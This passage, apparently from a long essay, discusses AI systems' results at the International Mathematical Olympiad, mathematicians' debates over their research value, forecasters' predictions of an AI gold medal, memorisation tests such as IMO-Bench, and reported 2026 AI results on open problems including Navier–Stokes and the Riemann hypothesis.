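When Jiang asked in the same thread whether AlphaProof could already help with research, Kevin Buzzard said no. "IMO is child's play compared to research mathematics", he wrote, because an advance in research can take a person months or years. He later gave a stronger reason, which is that IMO problems need only "a small and well-defined list of techniques" that excludes, for example, calculus and group theory. A system could master every technique on the list and still be unable to help with a research problem that requires a different one.

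Another participant asked whether this called for a contest with harder techniques, and Buzzard admitted that his standards might be impossible to meet. He could set the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, but he said everybody knew that was ridiculous in 2024. He could complain that the system had already seen the proof of any known theorem, or all the techniques needed for a new problem of a familiar type.

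Will Sawin, another mathematician in the thread, suggested turning to the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many have elementary statements, and people solve some of them fairly often. Because the problems are unsolved, a system can't have seen the answers, but many are much easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Sawin added that even if known techniques are enough for some of these problems, working out which technique fits which problem would be an achievement. This weakens Buzzard's argument, because a short list of techniques doesn't make it easy to choose and combine them, even at the IMO.

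Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, thought AlphaProof was much closer to being useful than Buzzard did. Suppose a researcher hopes to prove that A implies C by showing that A implies B and B implies C. The researcher may expect the first step to be fairly easy and the second to be hard, without being sure that either is true. Morrison argued that a machine that could sometimes confirm the easy step would save a lot of time, even if nobody could understand its proof. Buzzard first misread this as a machine that would suggest B, which he agreed would be a powerful tool.

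Luigi Massacci, who had advised DeepMind on Lean, objected that Google has far more computing power than a mathematician with a laptop, and that an answer is less useful if it arrives after the mathematician has retired. The later figure of 500 chip-days per problem supports his objection, at least for hard statements. Morrison expected computers to become faster.

Timothy Gowers, who had marked the 2024 solutions, was also more optimistic than Buzzard. In a remark Buzzard quoted, Gowers told the *New York Times* that if DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems, "a useful research tool can't be all that far away". Buzzard thought they might disagree because they worked in different fields. Gowers had recently helped to prove a conjecture that is easy to state in Lean, whereas in Buzzard's part of number theory, even stating interesting theorems was well beyond Lean.

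The two sides were partly answering different questions. Morrison and Gowers were discussing a tool to help a mathematician who already has a plan, and skill at proving short, clearly stated results is directly relevant to that. Buzzard was discussing the research itself. Hubert and colleagues later conceded his main point, writing that contest problems draw on a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts", while research also has to extend the library. But Gowers was right about how soon a useful tool would arrive. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that by June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right.

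### Deep Think outside the contest

Deep Think needs no formal language or deduction program, so it avoids the most obvious limits on the two earlier systems. A Google representative said the company had used AlphaProof to generate training data for Deep Think, which suggests that a narrow system's proofs can help train a general one.

Google DeepMind gave Deep Think a corpus of solutions and general hints, which may have made it look more general than it was. Willison noted that OpenAI said it had not optimised its own model for IMO questions. The hints probably mattered less than the training, since Huang and Yang did as well without their hints. Olympiad training may be fair, but it makes the score weaker evidence of ability elsewhere.

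The most detailed outside test is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned the test, but Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch tested the public version, a weaker variation of the gold-medal model. It scored 61% on the 2025 IMO in Google's own evaluation, enough for bronze. It could also run code and search the web.

The public version did well on advanced mathematics problems with short answers. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of unpublished problems, it scored 29% on the three lower tiers, which run from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and 10% on the hardest tier. Both were records at the time. Epoch attributed the progress mainly to wider knowledge and more accurate calculation. Epoch was less sure that the test measured creativity, because a model that knows the literature well has less to invent.

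Epoch therefore also gave Deep Think two of the harder problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and Deep Think failed every time. The problems and solutions were public before the model's training data ended, which should have made them easier. One was the snail puzzle, whose surprising answer is that the snail needs only three attempts. Deep Think gave that answer four times, always with completely wrong reasoning. The other was the hardest problem that AlphaProof had solved the year before. The correct answer was 2, but Deep Think answered 1 in nine of its ten tries.

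Two mathematicians tried the same version on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili found that it quickly identified the real difficulty in an argument, but in six of his eight cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the result. Dan Romik asked it to look for mistakes in his graduate textbook, and it found a real logical error along with many false alarms. He thought it lacked the originality of a good mathematician but could do delicate work that would take a professional considerable effort. So the public version was already useful outside contests, mostly where a researcher could check its output. Its failures on the two olympiad problems don't show that the stronger model used in the 2025 contest would fail on them too.

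### IMO-Bench and memorised problems

Google tested the gold-medal model on IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests designed partly to detect memorising (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). One test has 400 short-answer problems from past contests, which the team altered by renaming points, changing numbers, adding irrelevant information or rewriting the problem in an equivalent form. In one case they turned a problem about three positive numbers x, y and z into one about a triangle with sides a, b and c, by substituting x = a + b − c and two similar expressions.

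Every model did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Memorising is one likely reason, but some changes also made the problems harder, so the drop doesn't measure memorising alone. The gold-medal model scored 80.0% on the altered set, ahead of 73.1% for Grok 4, the best model from another company. Combinatorics was still its weakest subject, at 69%, compared with 88% in geometry.

A second test requires full proofs, which human experts marked out of seven. Its advanced half has 30 problems, of which 18 are new, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come unchanged from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

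| Model | All 30 advanced problems | New problems | Altered IMO 2024 | Unchanged USA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, gold-medal version | 65.7% | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Deep Think, public version | 37.6% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 23.3% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |

The last three columns are the most informative. Grok 4 Heavy did very well on the published American problems and badly on everything else, as one would expect if it had learned those problems or similar ones. The gold-medal model scored nearly as well on new problems as on published ones, so memorised solutions can't explain most of its results. Its 76.2% on the altered 2024 problems is 32 points out of 42. The four problems outside combinatorics are worth at most 28 points, so it must have earned at least four on the two combinatorics problems, which AlphaProof had failed to solve.

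These figures call for some caution because the team that built Deep Think also wrote the test. Luong and colleagues say that the benchmarks were crucial to developing the model, and on the project's website, also titled *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, they mention grading proofs from 170 internal systems during development. If a team tests many versions on the same problems and keeps the best, that version's score tends to be somewhat too high. The model's lead over its rivals on this test is therefore less reliable evidence than its similar scores on old and new problems.

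Scores have risen quickly since then. Wizwand's March 2026 list, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, gives scores on the advanced problems of 91.9% for Aletheia, a newer Google system, and 76.7% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. DeepSeek-Math-V2, a Chinese model, scored 61.9%, close to the gold-medal model's result. Luong and colleagues had published the problems by then, so later models may already have seen even the 18 new ones.

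## What the results implied about future AI

Commentators disagreed about whether the 2025 gold-medal result came earlier than expected and about what it meant for AI outside contests. These are separate questions, because a result can surprise everyone and still be of little use for predicting what AI will do elsewhere.

### How surprising the gold was

The best-known forecasts came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. They had been arguing about how AI progress would unfold and wanted a prediction they clearly disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. An AI won gold in 2025, and Christiano accepted that the result counted.

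Christiano scored the bet in bits, which measure how much more probability one forecaster gave the outcome than the other. Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI had succeeded, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought failure likely. Christiano added that neither of them had studied the question carefully and that readers could reasonably keep roughly the same views either way.

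The arguments over marking made no difference to the bet. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, Christiano said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would also let a system write many candidate proofs, as long as it chose which one to submit. But he insisted on the 4.5-hour limit and gave no partial credit.

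Christiano's second forecast held up better: he gave under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. By his rule, the hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 would not have counted even if it had come within the time limit. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither Google's system nor OpenAI's solved it. A former contestant had described almost this outcome in a reply to Christiano's post. Based on the 2015 exam paper, the contestant thought a specialised program might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

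Other forecasters in 2022 also thought a gold unlikely. In a tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) put the chance of a gold by July 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Mowshowitz reproduced median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

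| When | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Christiano | Gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Under 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | The same | Over 16% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Gold by July 2025 | 2.3% |
| 2022 | Specialists | The same | 8.6% |
| June or July 2025 | Manifold traders | Gold in 2025 within the students' time limits | 38% |
| Before the 2025 contest | Epoch AI | AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes a result | 70% |
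| Before the 2025 contest | Epoch AI | A language model solves three problems | 60% |
| Before the 2025 contest | Epoch AI | A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% |

The 38% comes from *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, another Manifold market, whose rules set no limit on computing power. Prices like this one reflected doubts about both what AI could do and whether any company would enter. One forecaster later recalled that the odds had fallen from 50% to about 26% in the final week because nobody had heard of a company trying.

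An AI gold medal in July 2025 was a moderate surprise to traders. Epoch AI had expected one, but from AlphaProof. It had guessed that the best language model working in ordinary language, probably Deep Think, would win a bronze or a silver.

### A test with nothing between 25 and 50

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch argued that people had learned little from the gold about what AI could do. It relied on the MOHS scale, which Evan Chen uses to rate the difficulty of contest problems from 5 (easy) to 50 ("brutal").

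| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | How Epoch AI saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Easy after one insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Surprisingly straightforward |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Straightforward |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard, needing creativity and abstraction |

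An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or less and one rated 50. Epoch AI found only one other year since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or less, and only two other problems rated 50. Only six contestants completely solved problem 6 in 2025.

Suppose that a system solves every problem up to some rating and none above it. On the 2025 paper, it would score 35 points whether its limit was 25, 30, 40 or 45. That score therefore does not change the relative odds of those limits. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The 2025 paper could not show whether Deep Think had caught up with AlphaProof, or even improved since May, unless Deep Think solved a problem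 that defeated nearly all the students.

Real systems don't have such a clean limit, and Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed on one rated 35. In 2025 the easiest problem was harder for language models than its rating of 5 suggests. The task is to find how many lines can avoid being parallel to a triangle's sides when n lines cover a triangular array of points. A person notices that when n is at least 4, one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines, and repeating the step brings n down to 3. Chen's solution does this in a sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's systems needed paragraphs of algebra. Their correct proofs were still an advance over the public models that MathArena tested, none of which solved the problem.

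Problem 3, by contrast, can mostly be solved by taking obvious steps of the kind language models handle well. It concerns functions f for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ, and trying prime numbers next leads to most of the rest of the solution.

Epoch AI had given a language model a 5% chance of solving problem 3. The problem's low difficulty rating came from Chen rather than from Epoch, which had a reason to explain away its failed forecast. Epoch had picked problem 3 as a marker because it is normally hard, but Greg Burnham, who had published the forecasts, pointed out that more than 15% of contestants solved this one, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

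Epoch did credit the two companies with progress in reliability. Each system submitted one proof per problem, and all five were free of logical gaps. To have a 50% chance of five correct proofs, a system must get each one right about 87% of the time. Epoch found this more interesting because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, although people agree closely on what makes one valid. An AI that had learned such a standard might learn similar ones in other fields where experts recognise good work but can't automate the check. OpenAI's Alexander Wei also said that his company's model detected that it had no correct solution to problem 6. That would help researchers, who lose time on confident wrong answers.

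### The arguments over research in July 2025

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had asked Wei about problem 6 because he thought the answer mattered for forecasting how useful the models would be. Litt called it nonsense to claim that anyone with a decent university education could solve most IMO problems. But he also wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a shortage of training data. He acknowledged that companies might solve some or all of them soon, or might already have done so, and thought it pretty likely that many would be solved during his career.

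In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scores "awfully impressive" but said it was too early to tell whether they mattered for research. Neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones, so Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would help with other kinds of problem. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". By their count, an AI system had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, in 1996.

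Mowshowitz thought the results called for a large update to expectations about AI. He conceded that the scores were not so remarkable, given how easy problem 3 was, but he was impressed that general language models had achieved them without tools. He took this as a sign of large gains in other kinds of reasoning. He found OpenAI's result more meaningful than Google DeepMind's because OpenAI said it had done very little IMO-specific work, but he admitted that nobody knew how far the methods would carry over.

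Mowshowitz and Litt agreed about the timescales but drew opposite conclusions from them. Wei had ranked four mathematics tests by how long a skilled person takes per problem: about 0.1, 1, 10 and, for the IMO, 100 minutes. Six months of full-time research is roughly 60,000 minutes, or 600 times as long as an IMO problem. That is nearly three more factors of ten, about as far as AI had already come since the simplest test. Litt saw no guarantee that engineering alone would close that gap. Mowshowitz asked why progress should stop at the IMO, and suspected that each further factor of ten would be easier than the last.

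Three years earlier, Christiano wrote that an IMO gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In odds, that is a change from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies he considered a gold twice as likely in a world on course for such AI as in one that wasn't. He also said the change would be somewhat smaller if the AI failed on the hardest problems, as it did. A factor of two or less is evidence, but far too weak to justify expecting famous conjectures to be resolved within eighteen months.

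### What happened in 2026

The first results from Luong's own team supported the cautious view. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) described Aletheia, a research system built around Deep Think. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it for flaws, then revises it or starts again, and it can report failure. The team ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and Aletheia solved four on its own, or about 0.6%. On a scale of significance from 0 to 4, the team rated three of the solutions 0 and the fourth 1.

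Aletheia also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, and the team rated it level 2, "publishable quality". Mathematicians worked with the AI on the other level 2 results and on 18 further problems in computer science, physics and economics. This work included disproving a 2015 conjecture with a counterexample of only three items. The team claimed no results at level 3 (a major advance) or level 4 (a landmark).

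Luong and Mirrokni also published results comparing Deep Think's performance on contest problems and more advanced mathematics. The January 2026 version reached about 90% on olympiad-level proofs but scored at most about 38% on an internal set of doctoral-level exercises. So seven months after the gold-medal result, olympiad ability had carried over only in part, even to exercises with known solutions.

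By autumn the cautious forecasts looked very different. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, with its results written in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those it tried. For another 27% of the 372, it had settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and within days the company had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete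 science fiction".

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis working with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, and it controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note accompanied by computer code, with no conventional paper. The code is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it within about a day, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs checked the proof.

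djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in early December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

The cautious timelines were wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after Litt's remark about it. Litt had given no date and had left room for fast progress, so he made a smaller error than Davis and Marcus did with "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes announcement came months after Schmidt's one-year deadline, but Davis and Marcus had dismissed the possibility altogether.

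Litt's comparison of working times also failed, though this doesn't quite vindicate Mowshowitz. Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, close to the length of one IMO session. The model solved problems that had held people up for much longer, and it did so without the months of sustained work that Litt had supposed research would require and that the next steps on Wei's ladder implied.

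None of this shows that the olympiad scores predicted the research results. Epoch's objection still holds, since systems of quite different ability would have scored the same 35 points on the 2025 exam. Deep Think won gold in July 2025 but still had not made a major advance by February 2026, so something changed that the score had not measured. The 2026 contest results did not show who led in research either. RedNote and Huawei earned the perfect scores that the IMO's organisers graded, but the breakthroughs that autumn came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

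The reliability that Epoch credited was more plausibly an early sign, because one wrong step invalidates a long proof. But this connection is also weak. Lean checked the Riemann proof and many of the October results, as it had checked AlphaProof's work in 2024, so those results depended less on the skill that was new in 2025, which was writing a correct proof in ordinary language without a program to check it.

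Correctly predicting that AI would win gold at the IMO does not give a forecaster special authority on what comes next. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions, including the one about the IMO, and their views on long-term risks to humanity.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a statement titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

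This objection differs from Litt's and Marcus's, and better results don't answer it. A famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely solve one without finding ideas that others could learn and reuse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks such ideas can still be found. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 October papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He gave this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to hand that task to AI as well. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, and said they looked forward to the work that would explain its ideas.
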